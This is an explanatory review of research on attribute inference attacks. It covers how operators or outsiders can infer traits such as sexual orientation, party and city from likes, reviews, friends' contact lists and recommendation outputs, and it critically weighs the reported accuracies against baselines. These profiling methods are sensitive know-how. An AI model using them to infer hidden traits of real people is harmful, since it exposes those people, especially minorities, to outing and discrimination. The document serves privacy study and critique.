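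Real targets don't come in pairs, and this matters a lot when a trait is rare. Out of 1,000 men in the sample, 43 are gay according to the "interested in" field of their profiles. If the model's scores follow bell curves of equal width in the two groups, a cut-off low enough to find half of the gay men would also pick out about 46 straight men. Just under a third of the men picked out would then be gay, which is about seven times the base rate and could do real harm. Yet overall accuracy would be about 93%, lower than the 95.7% from guessing "straight" for everyone.

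Under the same assumption about scores, if the parties split the sample 65 to 35 as liberals and conservatives did, an AUC of 0.85 for politics would mean naming the right party for about 79% of people, compared with a baseline of 65%. This is far better than the result for first-year students, whose tastes predicted their politics worse than the baseline did. One possible reason is that the new sample had 9,752 people with known views, about ten times as many.

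For traits on a numerical scale, Kosinski and colleagues report correlations between predicted and actual values of 0.75 for age, 0.43 for the personality trait of openness, 0.40 for extraversion and 0.17 for satisfaction with life. The figure for openness is close to 0.50, the correlation between people's openness scores on two different occasions, so they conclude that Likes are roughly as informative about openness as the questionnaire. This is partly because the questionnaire itself is not very reliable. A correlation of 0.43 accounts for less than a fifth of the variation between people, so predictions about any one person can still be quite wrong.

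Few of the predictions relied on obvious clues. Fewer than 5% of the users identified as gay had liked an explicitly gay group, so the model used popular pages that were only moderately informative, such as Britney Spears's. Liking curly fries was among the best predictors of high intelligence, though the two have no obvious connection. Someone who avoids every page about a trait may still reveal it through other Likes. Even one Like made predictions more accurate than guessing, though each additional Like helped less.

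In *BlurMe*, Weinsberg, Bhagat and Ioannidis (2012) inferred gender from film ratings alone. They represented each user as a list of ratings, with a zero for each film not rated, and trained standard classifiers on users who had disclosed their gender. Strucks, Slokom and Larson (2019) report an accuracy of 80.2% for one of these classifiers, logistic regression. The data, from a film site called MovieLens, contain about 2.5 men for every woman, so guessing "man" every time would be right for about 71% of users. The classifier made roughly a third fewer errors than this guess would.

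In both studies the user had already left a record, but *Recommending with an Agenda* (Bhagat, Weinsberg and colleagues, 2013) considered a recommender that chooses what to ask. New users expect to be asked to rate a few items, and they can't easily tell whether those items were picked to learn their tastes or their politics. The researchers added a term to matrix factorisation for how much a trait shifts each item's rating, beyond the user's individual tastes. One strategy is to ask first about the items where the trait makes the most difference. Another is to choose each question based on the answers so far, to minimise the chance of a wrong guess about the trait.

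After ten questions, their approach was 3% to 20% more accurate than the alternatives, depending on the dataset, and its recommendations were about as good as those based on arbitrarily chosen questions. When classifiers could use everything a user had rated, ordinary logistic regression on the raw ratings did better than the version based on vectors. It distinguished Democrats from Republicans with an AUC of 0.78, using their ratings of up to 50 television programmes. Short vectors lose some information, but they are useful when the system has only a few answers.

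These were simulations in which the system could ask only about items the person had rated. Gong and Liu doubt that real users would bother to review whatever films an attacker chose.

*What demographic attributes do our digital footprints reveal?* (Hinds and Joinson, 2018) reviews 327 studies that predicted demographic traits from online traces, but it is much better evidence that writing reveals gender than that likes and ratings do. Accuracy for gender often reached 80% or more. Among the studies of gender on social media, 123 used people's language and only two used Facebook likes. Of all 241 papers on gender, 105 came from a single series of workshops in which teams competed on the same datasets.

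### Combining friends with similar users

Gong and Liu's 2016 attack, VIAL, uses both friends and similar users. It starts with a graph of three kinds of node: 1,111,905 users of Google+, 48,706 items such as apps and books that they had reviewed on Google Play, and 210 attribute values, each a major, employer or city. Lines connect each user to their friends, the items they reviewed and the attribute values they list. Two strangers who reviewed the same app are therefore two steps apart.

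The attack gives the target a fixed stock of votes and spreads them through the graph in rounds:

1. **Dividing.** Each user passes on their votes in equal shares to three groups: friends, people who reviewed the same items, and people who list the same attribute values. Users for whom one group is empty divide their votes between the others, so a target who lists no attributes splits them between friends and similar users.
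2. **Returning.** In every round, 10% of each user's votes go back to the target instead of onwards.
3. **Summing.** Each user adds up the votes they have received, and the next round begins. After 20 rounds the totals have settled.
4. **Predicting.** Each user divides their final votes equally among the attribute values they list, and the attack predicts the value with the most votes.

The first three steps amount to repeating one formula:

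s ← α e + (1 − α) Mᵀ s

The vector s records how many votes each user holds, M gives the share of those votes that each user passes to every other user, e assigns all the votes to the target, and α is the 10% of votes that return to the target.

Dividing the votes makes rare behaviour count for more. If a target has reviewed ten apps, each app carries a tenth of the votes meant for similar users. Each reviewer of an app with five reviewers then gets a fiftieth of those votes, while each reviewer of an app with 100,000 gets a millionth. Returning votes to the target keeps them from drifting away. Gong and Liu prove that without this step the votes would end up distributed the same way whichever target they started from, and the attack would predict the same city for everyone.

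VIAL also produces a confidence score. It sorts the vote totals for all candidate values into a high cluster and a low cluster, and the score is the difference between the two clusters' averages. A high score means that a few values clearly stand out. The attacker can decline to make a prediction for targets with a low score.

Limiting predictions to the more confident half raised the attack's precision for cities from 57% to over 90%. For all test users, its average precision across majors, employers and cities was 7 percentage points higher than the best friend-based attack's and 22 points higher than the best behaviour-based attack's. These differences and the relative gains in the paper imply the approximate precision levels below.

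| Method | Average precision for majors, employers and cities |
|---|---|
| Guessing the most common values | about 7% |
| VIAL without friendship links | about 21% |
| Logistic regression on friends and behaviour together | about 27% |
| Best attack based on friends | about 36% |
| VIAL | about 43% |

Friends were more informative than similar users here. All three traits describe places where people meet, and the experiments at Rice University had already shown that friendships can reveal such traits well. Adding similar users helped only with a suitable method. Combining friends and reviews in one long list for a logistic regression gave worse results than using friends alone.

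The best attack based on behaviour was Gong and Liu's own, a version of VIAL without the friendship links. Logistic regression on ratings, the method from the film study, scored another 6 points lower. It made almost no difference whether users had rated an item highly or merely reviewed it, so most of the information was in which items they had chosen.

In *Attribute Inference Attacks in Online Social Networks*, an extended version of the study, Gong and Liu (2018) also predicted broader categories. Precision was 82% for the country where someone had lived, 64% for type of employer, and 55% for type of major. They suggest that location is easier to predict because some apps are popular only in certain cities, and apps for different countries may use different languages. Behaviour reveals most about traits that affect what people can use or have reason to use.

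The 57% applies to people with a fairly rich public record who came from well-represented cities, so it doesn't imply that VIAL could place 57% of the whole network. Gong and Liu took the 100 most common entries for each attribute and merged duplicates, which left 62 majors, 78 employers and 70 cities. For each of these 210 values, they randomly picked five users who listed it and had reviewed at least five items, about 1,050 people in all. Only about 8% of the 1.1 million users listed one of the cities, and only 33% had reviewed anything.

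Taking five people per value also gave small cities as much weight as large ones. This lowers the baseline, because guessing the most common city is right less often when the targets are spread more evenly than real users. It may also make the attack harder, since small cities have fewer people to learn from. We therefore can't assume that the large relative gain over guessing would hold for ordinary users.

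### What a recommender's outputs give away

So far the attacker has been able to see what people liked, rated or reviewed. Many services keep those records private but publish recommendations based on them, such as "Customers who bought this item also bought". *You Might Also Like* (Calandrino, Kilzer and colleagues, 2011) showed that an outsider can sometimes infer one person's transactions from these lists.

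The outsider must already know some of the items in the target's history, perhaps from public reviews. Suppose the outsider knows that the target owns four obscure books, and watches each book's list of related titles for several weeks. If the same new title appears or rises on most of the four lists at about the same time, someone who owns all four books has probably just added it, and few people besides the target own all four. Well-known books are less useful because thousands of other readers also affect their lists.

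On LibraryThing, a site where people catalogue their books, this produced 58 inferences per user with 50% accuracy, or six per user with 90% accuracy if the attacker demanded stronger evidence. In a simulation with Netflix ratings, it recovered 4.5% of the transactions of users who were active enough, at 90% accuracy. One correct inference is enough to do harm if the purchase reveals, say, a medical condition.

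Calandrino and colleagues' attack is almost the reverse of inferring a trait from similar users. VIAL and matrix factorisation rely on patterns that many people share, and become more reliable as more people resemble the target. The attack detects one person's effect on the totals, so it works best when nobody resembles the target and can't work at all if the target isn't in the database. The researchers compared the two approaches on Hunch, a site that asked users multiple-choice questions and published statistics on the answers. For eight simulated users, the attack recovered about 74% of the hidden answers, while a predictor based on correlations between other people's answers recovered about 34%.

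The recommendations a person receives can also reveal their traits. *Multi-Scenario User Profile Construction via Recommendation Lists* (2026) reports inferring gender from recommendation lists with up to 76.4% accuracy on MovieLens data. That is only about five points better than guessing "man" for everyone. The inferred age group was right 46.5% of the time, with seven to choose from, and the inferred occupation was right 21.4% of the time, with 21 to choose from.

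Outsiders can infer more when people's profiles are public. Moore, Wei and colleagues (2013), in *Understanding Site-Based Inference Potential for Identifying Hidden Attributes*, inferred some hidden attributes well from nearly 180,000 public LinkedIn and Google+ profiles without using friendship links. But an outsider who sees only a recommender system's recommendations must already know part of the target's history, wait for the recommendations to change, and then separate the target's effect on them from everyone else's.

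The operator has the table of users and items that those lists are computed from. It can compute a vector for every user, fit a regression to the users who disclose a trait, and use it to predict that trait for everyone else. It can also choose which questions the system asks next, which outsiders rarely can. Hiding the raw records and limiting what the published lists reveal would make Calandrino and colleagues' attack harder, but the operator could still infer traits as well as before.

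## Can someone who discloses nothing be profiled?

Likes, ratings and reviews can reveal a person's traits only if the person has left some. For someone who has left none, an operator could still build a shadow profile from what other people, such as friends, disclose. That person could be a member who hides a trait but whose friends the operator can see, or someone with no account, about whom the operator has only a phone number or e-mail address from other people's contact lists.

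*Online Privacy as a Collective Phenomenon* (Sarigol, Garcia and Schweitzer, 2014) describes a 2013 bug which revealed that Facebook had been gathering users' e-mail addresses and phone numbers from other people's contact lists. Garcia's lecture slides, *Complex Privacy in Online Social Networks*, put the number of people affected at 6 million. But having someone's contact details is far from knowing their politics.

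### Members who hide a trait

Sarigol and colleagues tested how much further an operator could go, using an archived copy of Friendster, a social network that preceded Facebook. They had 3,431,335 public profiles, with about 11 million friendships between them. They studied sexual orientation, a trait that can put people in danger if others learn it or guess it wrongly. Of the members, 1,027,400 had said they were interested in dating or relationships with men, women or both. The researchers combined this with each member's gender to form six categories, which they acknowledged were a simplification.

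They left the answers of a random 10% to 90% of these members visible and hid the rest. They then used a standard classifier to try to recover the hidden answers from summaries of the people up to three links away, such as their average age and how many had stated each orientation. There is little evidence on this trait. Hinds and Joinson found only seven studies that had tried to infer it, two of them on Friendster.

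Predictions improved as more of the other members disclosed. The researchers measured accuracy with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when predictions match the truth no more often than chance would and 1 when they always match. Averaged over the six categories, kappa rose at a rate that would add only 0.12 between nobody disclosing and everybody disclosing. The figure was 0.24 for gay men and 0.02 for straight men, which suggests that other people's openness can reduce a minority's privacy much more than the majority's. Once about 30% of members disclosed, it mattered little which members they were, so a member who wanted to stay hidden would gain little from persuading one or two friends to keep quiet.

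For one small group, about 2% of the population, precision reached 60%, or 30 times the group's share. Recall stayed between 2% and 4%. At 60% precision and 4% recall, the classifier would find 40 out of every 1,000 group members who had hidden the trait and wrongly label about 27 people from outside the group. An operator could not use this method to list the group's members, but it could still do serious harm to the few people it labeled, whether or not the label was right.

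### People with no account

Researchers rarely have data on people who never joined a network, so they look back to a time when current members had not yet joined. Friendster numbered its accounts in order of joining, so Sarigol and colleagues could treat the earliest members as the whole network and everyone who came later as a non-member. They assumed that 50%, 70% or 90% of members had shared their contact lists. For each non-member, the classifier had information only about the members who listed them and those members' friends.

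Predictions about non-members improved as the network grew. Kappa rose at a rate of 0.12 if half the members shared their contacts and 0.16 if 90% did, though it did not detectably rise for the small group with 60% precision. Contact sharing affected recall more than precision, because the operator can't profile a non-member who appears on nobody's list.

When 60% of people had joined and 90% of them shared their contacts, the classifier chose the right category for 52% of the non-members who had at least one friend in the network. The largest of the six categories contained about 47% of the members with a stated orientation, so always guessing it would have been almost as accurate if later joiners had a similar mix.

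*Leaking privacy and shadow profiles in online social networks* (Garcia, 2017) reports a similar audit of Friendster that also covered relationship status. Predictions improved with the size of the network and with members' tendency to share contacts, and each factor multiplied the effect of the other. A likely reason is that the operator sees a non-member's friendship only if the friend has joined and shared their contacts. If half of a person's friends have joined and half of those share, the operator sees a quarter of the friendships. If both figures are 90%, it sees 81%. The same would apply to an assistant whose users upload their address books.

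Location predictions are easier to judge because their errors can be measured in kilometres. In *Collective aspects of privacy in the Twitter social network*, Garcia, Goel and colleagues (2018) started with 1,017 Twitter users and tried to predict where each had lived, using contacts who had joined earlier and used Twitter's phone app, which could read address books. They predicted the most common city among those contacts. This was right for 32% of the users whose city they could establish, and half of the predictions were within 68.7 km of the correct location. Predictions from randomly chosen users were almost never right and had a median error of 6,308.9 km. That baseline is very easy to beat because the random users came from all over the world, but a median error of 68.7 km is not much worse than the 28 to 57 km typical of methods that can use everything on Twitter.

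The researchers also tried to predict the general content of each person's short biography. Across the whole sample, contacts predicted it no better than random users did. They helped only for people with an above-average number of contacts. Friends may therefore reveal little about how someone would describe themselves, even where they reveal that person's city.

This test was somewhat easier than an operator's actual task. The researchers didn't have the original address books, so they substituted the accounts that each person mentioned at least four times after joining. A real operator would have to pick out a non-member's close friends from address books that might also include a plumber and a former landlord.

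Operators may also be able to fill in missing friendships. In *One Plus One Makes Three (for Social Networks)*, Horvát, Hanselmann and colleagues (2012) asked whether a social network's operator could infer that two non-members know each other. They used the Facebook friendships of students at five American universities, treating each university as a complete society, and simulated which students had joined and which of those had shared their contacts. A classifier trained on four universities made predictions for the fifth using only the pattern of links, such as how many member friends two non-members had in common and whether those friends knew each other.

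According to infoDOCKET's *New Research* (2012), the success rate in predicting which non-members know each other was about 40% under certain conditions. If 1,000 pairs of non-members who share a member friend know each other, and the operator picks the 1,000 pairs it considers most likely to, it would be right about roughly 400 of them. This is much better than guessing, because most pairs who share a friend don't know each other. But most of the inferred friendships would still be false, and those errors would carry over to any traits inferred from them. The study did not try to infer traits.

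Every "non-member" in these studies either joined later or was a member treated as a non-member in a simulation. People who never join may have fewer friends on the service or be less like those friends. Garcia and colleagues note that a full test would need data volunteered by people who have never had an account. They also found no evidence that companies build such profiles, only that it is possible.

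### Where the 95% figure comes from

*Information flow reveals prediction limits in online social activity* (Bagrow, Liu and Mitchell, 2019) estimated how well an ideal method could predict the next word that someone would write on Twitter. The study did not build any profiles, but a Netimperative news report on it, *Are ‘shadow profiles’ real?* (2019), said that friends' data could produce "a 95% accurate profile of non-users".

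Bagrow and colleagues collected the public posts of 927 users and of the 15 accounts that each user mentioned most. They first measured entropy, the average uncertainty about a user's next word. The users averaged about 6.6 bits, which is equivalent to choosing between 97 (2^6.6) equally likely words, although their vocabularies contained about 5,000.

The estimate depends on how often people repeat strings of words:

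h ≈ N log₂ N / Σ Λ(i)

Here N is the number of words in the text, and Λ(i) is the length of the shortest string starting at word i that has not appeared before. To measure what a contact reveals, the researchers looked for the user's strings in the contact's earlier posts instead. If a contact has written "see you at the game" and the user later writes "see you at the game tonight", the shortest new string starting at "see" has six words, and longer matches like this one lower the entropy.

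The next step converts entropy into predictability, written Π, which is the highest share of words that any method could guess correctly. It uses a result called Fano's inequality:

h ≤ H(Π) + (1 − Π) log₂(n − 1)

In this formula, n is the size of the user's vocabulary, and H(Π) is the uncertainty about whether a guess with probability Π of being right will succeed. The inequality assumes the case most favourable to the guesser. With 6.6 bits of uncertainty, the next word might be any of 97 equally likely words, and the best guess would be right about 1% of the time. Or one word might have a 54% chance, with the remaining probability spread evenly over thousands of others. Predictability is calculated for the second case, so a real method could be much less accurate. *Predictability of Complex Systems*, a general review by Xu, Bi and colleagues (2025), likewise treats predictability as a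 limit against which to compare the accuracy of algorithms.

| Earlier posts used to predict a user's next word | Highest possible accuracy |
|---|---|
| The user's own | about 53% |
| Unrelated accounts' | 51.2% |
| Contacts' | 60.8% |
| Contacts' and the user's own | 64.0% |

The last three figures are limits that the results approach as the number of accounts grows. The researchers extrapolated from only 15 contacts per user, where their fitted curve for contacts alone is at about 57%. The 95% is 60.8 divided by 64.0. It means that someone with all of the contacts' posts but none of the user's could in principle be nearly as accurate as someone with both.

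The result for friends should be compared with the result for unrelated accounts. Bagrow and colleagues ran two controls, one that swapped users' contacts at random and another that replaced each contact's posts with random English posts from the same hour. Both approached 51.2%, because strangers also write "happy birthday" and discuss the same news. Dividing 51.2 by 64.0 gives 80%, but this does not mean that random strangers provide an 80% accurate profile.

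A better measure of what friends reveal is how much they add to this floor. The following calculation is not in the paper:

(60.8 − 51.2) / (64.0 − 51.2) = 9.6 / 12.8 = 75%

Friends' posts provide about three quarters of the possible improvement over strangers' posts, and real contacts were more informative than either control. But the whole improvement is only 12.8 percentage points, and some of it may come from friends using the same slang or following the same team.

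The amount of text also matters. Posts from eight or nine contacts matched the predictability from a user's own posts, but the average user had written only about 27,000 words, and nine contacts would usually have written several times as much. With enough unrelated accounts, predictability still came within two points of that from the user's own posts.

These percentages do not measure how well anyone can infer a trait. Bagrow and colleagues suggest that a company could train a language model on the available posts and check what probability it assigns to the user making various political statements, but they did not test this. A model might predict "the" and "of" well without learning anything about the user's politics, or it might learn their politics from a single hashtag that hardly affects its average accuracy, so the 95% is not even an upper limit on trait inference. The study also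 included no non-users, since it needed all 927 people's posts to score the predictions.

### Friends compared with strangers who visit the same places

Bagrow and several others later applied the same approach to people's movements in *Contrasting social and non-social sources of predictability in human mobility* (Chen, Kelty and colleagues, 2021). They used records from three services on which people "checked in" at places they visited. They compared a person's friends with similar users, here strangers who often checked in at the same place and within the same hour as that person.

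On one of the services, Weeplaces, an ideal method could predict at most 47% of a person's next locations from their own history. The limit was 44% using only friends' histories and 40% using only the similar users' histories, or 94% and 85% of the limit for the person's own history. As in the Twitter study, these ratios compare upper limits, and those for friends and similar users were extrapolated from ten people of each kind. The main Weeplaces comparison covered only 199 users because it required people with at least ten friends and ten similar users in the data.

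Individually, friends were more informative than similar users. But on Weeplaces, three similar users revealed about as much as the most informative type of friend, the one who most often checked in at the same places. On another service, Gowalla, it took seven or eight. Similar users who visited the same places hours apart were about as informative as those who were there at the same time, probably because informativeness depends on how many places two people have in common.

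Adding data from ten similar users to the person's own history increased predictability by about 14%, compared with about 10% for ten friends. For an operator that already has plenty of data on someone, strangers could therefore be at least as useful as friends.

Chen and colleagues warn that people who share their location may also reveal the movements of strangers whose data are missing. Their method could not infer the movements of someone who had disclosed nothing, because it chose similar users by comparing their check-ins with the person's own. A friend's address book can identify someone who has never used a service, but an operator needs to know some of the places a person goes before it can tell which strangers go to the same ones.

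## When do the reported accuracies fail to hold?

Researchers usually test an attack on people whose trait they already know. Someone using the attack in practice may face harder conditions. The trait may be rare, the target's friends may all know each other, the target may have a reason to hide the trait, or the model may have been trained on people very different from the target.

### Rare traits

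Friends are weak evidence of a rare trait even when homophily is strong. Suppose 2% of people have a trait, and 10% of those people's friends have it too, five times the base rate. In a network of 1,000 people with ten friends each, the friend lists of people without the trait contain 9,800 names. By the same count as before, 180 of those names, or 1.84%, belong to people with the trait.

A friend with the trait therefore multiplies the odds that the target has it by 10/1.84, or 5.44, and a friend without it multiplies them by 90/98.16, or 0.917. If an attacker knows that one of the target's ten friends has the trait and the other nine do not, the result is

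odds = (2/98) × 5.44 × 0.917⁹ ≈ 0.051

Knowing that a friend has the trait more than doubles the probability that the person has it, but only to about 5%.

The probability passes 50% only when three of the ten friends have the trait. Suppose the attacker uses that threshold to label 100,000 people, and the friends are independent evidence. Only 7% of holders have three such friends, and about a third have none. The attacker would find 140 of the 2,000 holders and wrongly label 66 other people. Accuracy would be 98.1%, compared with 98.0% from guessing that nobody has the trait. It would be that high even though the method misses 1,860 holders, because almost all of the correct answers are about the 98,000 people without the trait. The Friendster classifier that found only 2% to 4% of a small group had the same weakness.

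The method can still do harm despite its low recall, because about two thirds of the people it labels do have the trait, which is 34 times the base rate. *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?* (Jayaraman and Evans, 2022) argues that the privacy risk depends mainly on whether an attacker can identify some holders of a minority trait with high confidence, and that average accuracy doesn't measure this.

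*Towards Better Attribute Inference Vulnerability Measures* (Francis and Wagner, 2025) describes how the US Census Bureau attacked its own published tables to see what could be inferred from them. Looking only at people who differed from the majority on their block, the Bureau could predict race or ethnicity with 95% precision for 0.3% of the population. That is about 900,000 people, but too small a share to affect an average much. Francis and Wagner recommend giving each prediction a confidence score and comparing the attack with a baseline on both precision and recall. In experiments on anonymised data, this approach, combined with a stronger baseline, found a risk in over a quarter of attacks that had been rated safe under an older measure.

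### Friends who know each other

These calculations treat ten friends as ten separate pieces of evidence. But a person's friends often know each other, partly because people tend to befriend their friends' friends. Sajjadi and colleagues note that this tendency, called triadic closure, helps explain why cliques form. Members of a clique may share a trait because they met in the same place or influenced each other, whether or not the target has it.

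A standard formula from survey statistics gives a rough idea of how much evidence is lost:

effective number of friends = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

Here n is the number of friends and ρ is the correlation between two friends' traits after allowing for the target's own traits. With 50 friends and a correlation of just 0.1, the result is 50/5.9, or about 8.5 friends.

Suppose two parties are equally popular, each friend has a 60% chance of sharing the target's party, and 30 of the target's 50 friends support one party while 20 support the other. Treating the friends as independent gives odds of 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, that the target supports the majority's party, which is a probability of 98%. If the evidence is worth only 1/5.9 as much, the odds are about 2 to 1 and the probability is 67%. The predicted party is the same, but assuming independence makes the prediction far too confident. This matters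 when an attacker acts only on the most confident predictions, because people with one tight group of friends may rank above others for whom the evidence is better.

Zhang and colleagues' derivation of the naive Bayes version of LINK for Facebook explicitly assumes that each of a user's links is independent of the others once the user's own label is known. They did not measure how overconfident this made the method, but they fit the final weights on a separate 10% of users, which can shrink exaggerated scores. An attacker with enough users whose labels are known can also adjust the scores, by checking how often predictions made with "98%" confidence are right. This corrects the average, but the method may still be overconfident about people with unusually close-knit friends.

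Different kinds of data about one person can also overlap. *Party Prediction for Twitter* (Pelrine, Imouza and colleagues, 2023) predicted whether 655 American users were Republicans or Democrats from seven kinds of data: retweets, mentions, quotes, hashtags, likes, the accounts they followed and the accounts that followed them. One kind of graph neural network was between 86% and 97% accurate with each kind of data alone. If the errors were independent, a majority vote among seven predictions that were each only 86% accurate would be right about 99% of the time. Combining all seven kinds of data gave 96.7% accuracy, compared with 96.5% for followed accounts alone. About 4% of the training labels were wrong, which may explain part of the shortfall from 99%.

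Data from different settings may overlap less than data from the same one. Zhang and colleagues found that people's connections on Facebook and Instagram overlapped little, and that combining several kinds of link improved their predictions. An operator could therefore gain more from adding another network than from collecting another kind of data on the same network.

### People who choose to hide a trait

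In most tests, researchers hide traits at random. Zheleva and Getoor did so on Flickr and Facebook. In their study of gender, Altenburger and Ugander assumed that people reveal information "completely at random", so that whether someone discloses a trait has nothing to do with their other traits. Altenburger and Ugander acknowledge in a later workshop paper, *Node Attribute Prediction*, that they did not explore other patterns of disclosure.

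Differences in who answers can matter a lot. Suppose 200 of 1,000 people have a trait. Only 10% of them say so, while half of the other 800 say they don't have it. Then 20 of the 420 people who answer have the trait (5%), compared with 180 of the 580 who stay silent (31%). A model trained on the people who answer would start from odds nine times too low for the silent people it is meant to predict.

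An attacker who knows how common the trait is can correct that error. It is harder to correct for people who hide a trait because their friends don't share it. Someone might keep quiet about politics because most of their friends support the other party. Guessing that person's party from their friends would then give the wrong answer, and a test on users who state their politics openly would not reveal the problem.

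Cohen and Ruths (2013), in *Classifying Political Orientation on Twitter*, compared three groups of American users: politicians, people whose profiles stated a party or political orientation, and people who discussed politics without declaring a side. To find the third group, they started with 10,000 users and searched their tweets for hashtags that both parties used about equally. They showed up to ten of these tweets per user to five paid workers, and kept the users whose party at least three workers agreed on. About 3% of the 10,000 remained.

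| Group | Users | Accuracy | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politicians | 397 | 91% | 51% |
| Declared a side in their profile | 1,837 | 84% | 53% |
| Discussed politics without declaring a side | 262 | 68% | 60% |

The drop looks even worse against baselines calculated from the number of Republicans and Democrats in each group. For the third group, the classifier was only eight percentage points more accurate than guessing "Democrat" every time. The small sample is unlikely to be the main reason, since the classifier reached 91% accuracy with 397 politicians. Earlier studies reported accuracy above 90%, but they tested their methods on politicians and people who declared their politics.

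This result is mostly about language, because the classifier relied mainly on words and hashtags. The topics associated with Republicans and Democrats overlapped by 37% among politicians and by 61% in the third group. Cohen and Ruths suggested that whom people follow might reveal more. Even their third group was probably easier to classify than most users, since it included only people whose party strangers could guess from a few tweets.

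Some evidence on followed accounts comes from two tests of a method that the political scientist Pablo Barberá published in 2015. Pelrine and colleagues report that it was right for 78% of about 42,000 users whose party came from official registration records. In their own test, it was right for 96.4% of users, but they had selected people with words such as "conservative" or "Biden" in their profiles. Registration records also cover people who never mention a party online. This difference in disclosure may not explain the whole gap, because the tests were years apart and differed in other ways, and some people's views no longer match their registration.

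The 78% can also be used to defend the attacks, because it is well above the 50% expected from guessing between two equal parties and the method needs only the accounts that a user follows. An operator could also learn some quiet users' politics from surveys or private conversations and train on those users. But none of these tests singled out people who were deliberately concealing their politics. Such a test is difficult because researchers would need the true answers of people who don't want to give them.

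### New users and new networks

Cohen and Ruths also trained a classifier on each of their three groups and tested it on the other two. Accuracy was between 54% and 72%, compared with 68% to 91% when a classifier was tested on the group it was trained on. (All of the cross-group results are above 50% in their table, although their text calls them worse than random guessing.) The groups expressed their politics differently, and only 9% of the most informative features, such as words and hashtags, were shared by politicians and people who discussed politics without declaring a side.

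Predictions based on people's links to other users can transfer to a new group of people much better than predictions based on their language. Pelrine and colleagues trained a simple method, label propagation, on politicians and tested it on members of the public.

| Data used | Accuracy on the public after training on politicians | After training on the public |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts that follow the user | 97.4% | 96.6% |
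| Accounts the user follows | 96.5% | 97.5% |
| Retweets | 95.7% | 97.9% |
| Hashtags | 82.1% | 92.6% |
| Quotes | 67.8% | 96.7% |
| Mentions | 58.2% | 92.0% |

A likely reason for the difference is that politicians often mention and quote their opponents to argue with them, but mostly follow and retweet their own side. So whether a method works on new people can depend on which data it uses. But these members of the public had declared a side, so the results don't show that links would work equally well for people who hadn't.

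The links also seem to stay informative for some time. Pelrine and colleagues chose users by what their profiles said around the 2020 election, but recorded whom they followed in the summer of 2022. A harder test would be to train a model on data from one year and apply it to new users in another.

Politicians and the public at least belonged to the same network. Altenburger and Ugander, in *Which Node Attribute Prediction Task Are We Solving?*, show why inferring traits in a separate network is much harder. LINK might learn at one college that being friends with student 17 suggests someone is a woman, but this is useless at another college, which has no student 17. A vote among friends also fails if nobody in the new network has disclosed the trait. The attacker can use only features that have the same meaning everywhere, such as how many friends someone has and how many of those friends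 know each other.

These features did not help much for gender. A model trained on Amherst College students performed poorly at other colleges, even though LINK could predict gender well within Amherst. Homophily doesn't solve the problem. In a simulated network with two groups of equal size, where everyone strongly prefers friends from their own group, swapping the groups' names would leave the pattern of friendships unchanged. Identifying which group is which therefore requires at least some labels from the new network.

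Some earlier evidence that a model trained on one network could work on another came from an easier task. Researchers used phone data from 94 people at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to predict who was a business student, training on one month and testing on the next. This worked well, but the two "networks" contained nearly the same people. Altenburger and Ugander call this across-layer prediction, to distinguish it from across-network prediction, in which the people are different.

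Real networks are rarely cut off from each other completely, and a few connections can greatly improve predictions from one to another. Altenburger and Ugander took two communities at Amherst and removed every friendship between them. LINK, trained on one, was then no better than chance on the other. Its performance rose quickly when they restored a few of the real friendships, and rose less when they added random ones instead. This favours an operator whose users are all connected through their contacts. However, matching students at separate colleges by network position achieved little, and *Taipan* lost accuracy even between two regions of one social network.

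### Population statistics or a leak

An attacker may also predict a trait correctly without learning much from the data or model under attack. Francis and Wagner give the example of an attack that infers the sex of construction workers from an anonymised dataset with 98% accuracy. If 98% of construction workers are men, the attacker could do as well by always guessing "man", which requires no information about the individuals in the dataset.

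Jayaraman and Evans asked whether attacks on trained models had the same flaw. In these attacks, the attacker knows most of a person's record, such as their age and occupation, and queries a model trained on the full record to work out the missing value. The researchers compared this with imputation, which fills in the missing value from patterns in other people's data, without using the model. They trained models on US census records and on Texas hospital records.

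For race in the census data, always guessing the most common value was right 78% of the time, and imputation was right 82% of the time. The best attack that could only query the model was right 83% of the time, and it also used imputation. Two other attacks of this kind were right only 6% of the time. Jayaraman and Evans conclude that such attacks had mostly been recovering population statistics.

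The researchers then developed an attack that examines the model's internal activity, and varied how many records from the same population the attacker already had. For each method, the table shows how many of the 100 patients it most confidently labeled Hispanic were in fact Hispanic. About 28% of all patients were Hispanic.

| Method | 5,000 records | 500 records | 50 records |
|---|---|---|---|
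| Imputation, without the model | 62% | 39% | 24% |
| Querying the model | 60% | 42% | 33% |
| Examining the model's internal activity | 64% | 51% | 50% |

With 5,000 records, the model added almost nothing. With only 50, imputation was no better than picking patients at random, and access to the model's internal activity doubled the precision. Information leaked by the model is therefore most useful to an outsider who knows little about the population. An operator with data on millions of people is closer to the 5,000-record case and can make good predictions without it.

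The choice of baseline can change a study's conclusion. Francis and Wagner describe a 2014 attack on a model for choosing warfarin doses. The attack's precision was 22% better than a baseline that used only how common each value was. When the baseline was instead the same attack on patients outside the training data, the gain was only 3%. *Neighborhood Watch* (2026), a study of synthetic data, likewise compares its attack with a baseline learned from separate data.

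*Disparate Privacy Vulnerability* (2025) argues that such comparisons between imputation and attacks on a model can understate how much the model leaks. An attacker's own data may come from a somewhat different population, which makes imputation less accurate. In especially vulnerable groups, attacks on the model did better than realistic imputation, so the model gave the attacker additional information.

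The distinction matters for choosing a remedy, but it may make no difference to the person. Suppose someone uses statistics about other people to infer, correctly, that a man is gay, and tells his family. He is harmed as much as if the information had come from his own record, and deleting that record would not have prevented the guess. Jayaraman and Evans accept that more accurate inferences about a person can be a privacy risk even if that person's data were never in the training set.

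Francis and Wagner work from a different principle that is central to the study of anonymised data. Under it, a dataset cannot violate the privacy of people who are not in it and who are independent of those who are. A target whose friends are in the dataset is not independent of them, because homophily links their traits. The principle therefore does not cover a guess based on the target's own contacts, though it may cover one based on what construction workers are like in general.

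### Checking a reported accuracy

Five questions help in judging any reported accuracy, and precision and recall also matter when the trait is rare. The table applies the five questions to one of Pelrine and colleagues' results, in which label propagation on retweets correctly identified the party of 95.7% of users.

| Question | Answer for the 95.7% |
|---|---|
| What is the baseline? | About 50%, because the two parties were roughly equal in the sample |
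| What is the coverage? | 91%; tossing a coin for everyone else would bring overall accuracy down to about 92% |
| Who was tested? | American Twitter users who discussed the 2020 election and had a political keyword in their profile |
| How were the labels hidden? | The method did not use the profiles, but the users had declared a side there, so they were not concealing it |
| Which network was it? | American Twitter for both training and testing; with Canadian data and five parties, the same method was 73% accurate |

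## What data about other people do deployed assistants hold?

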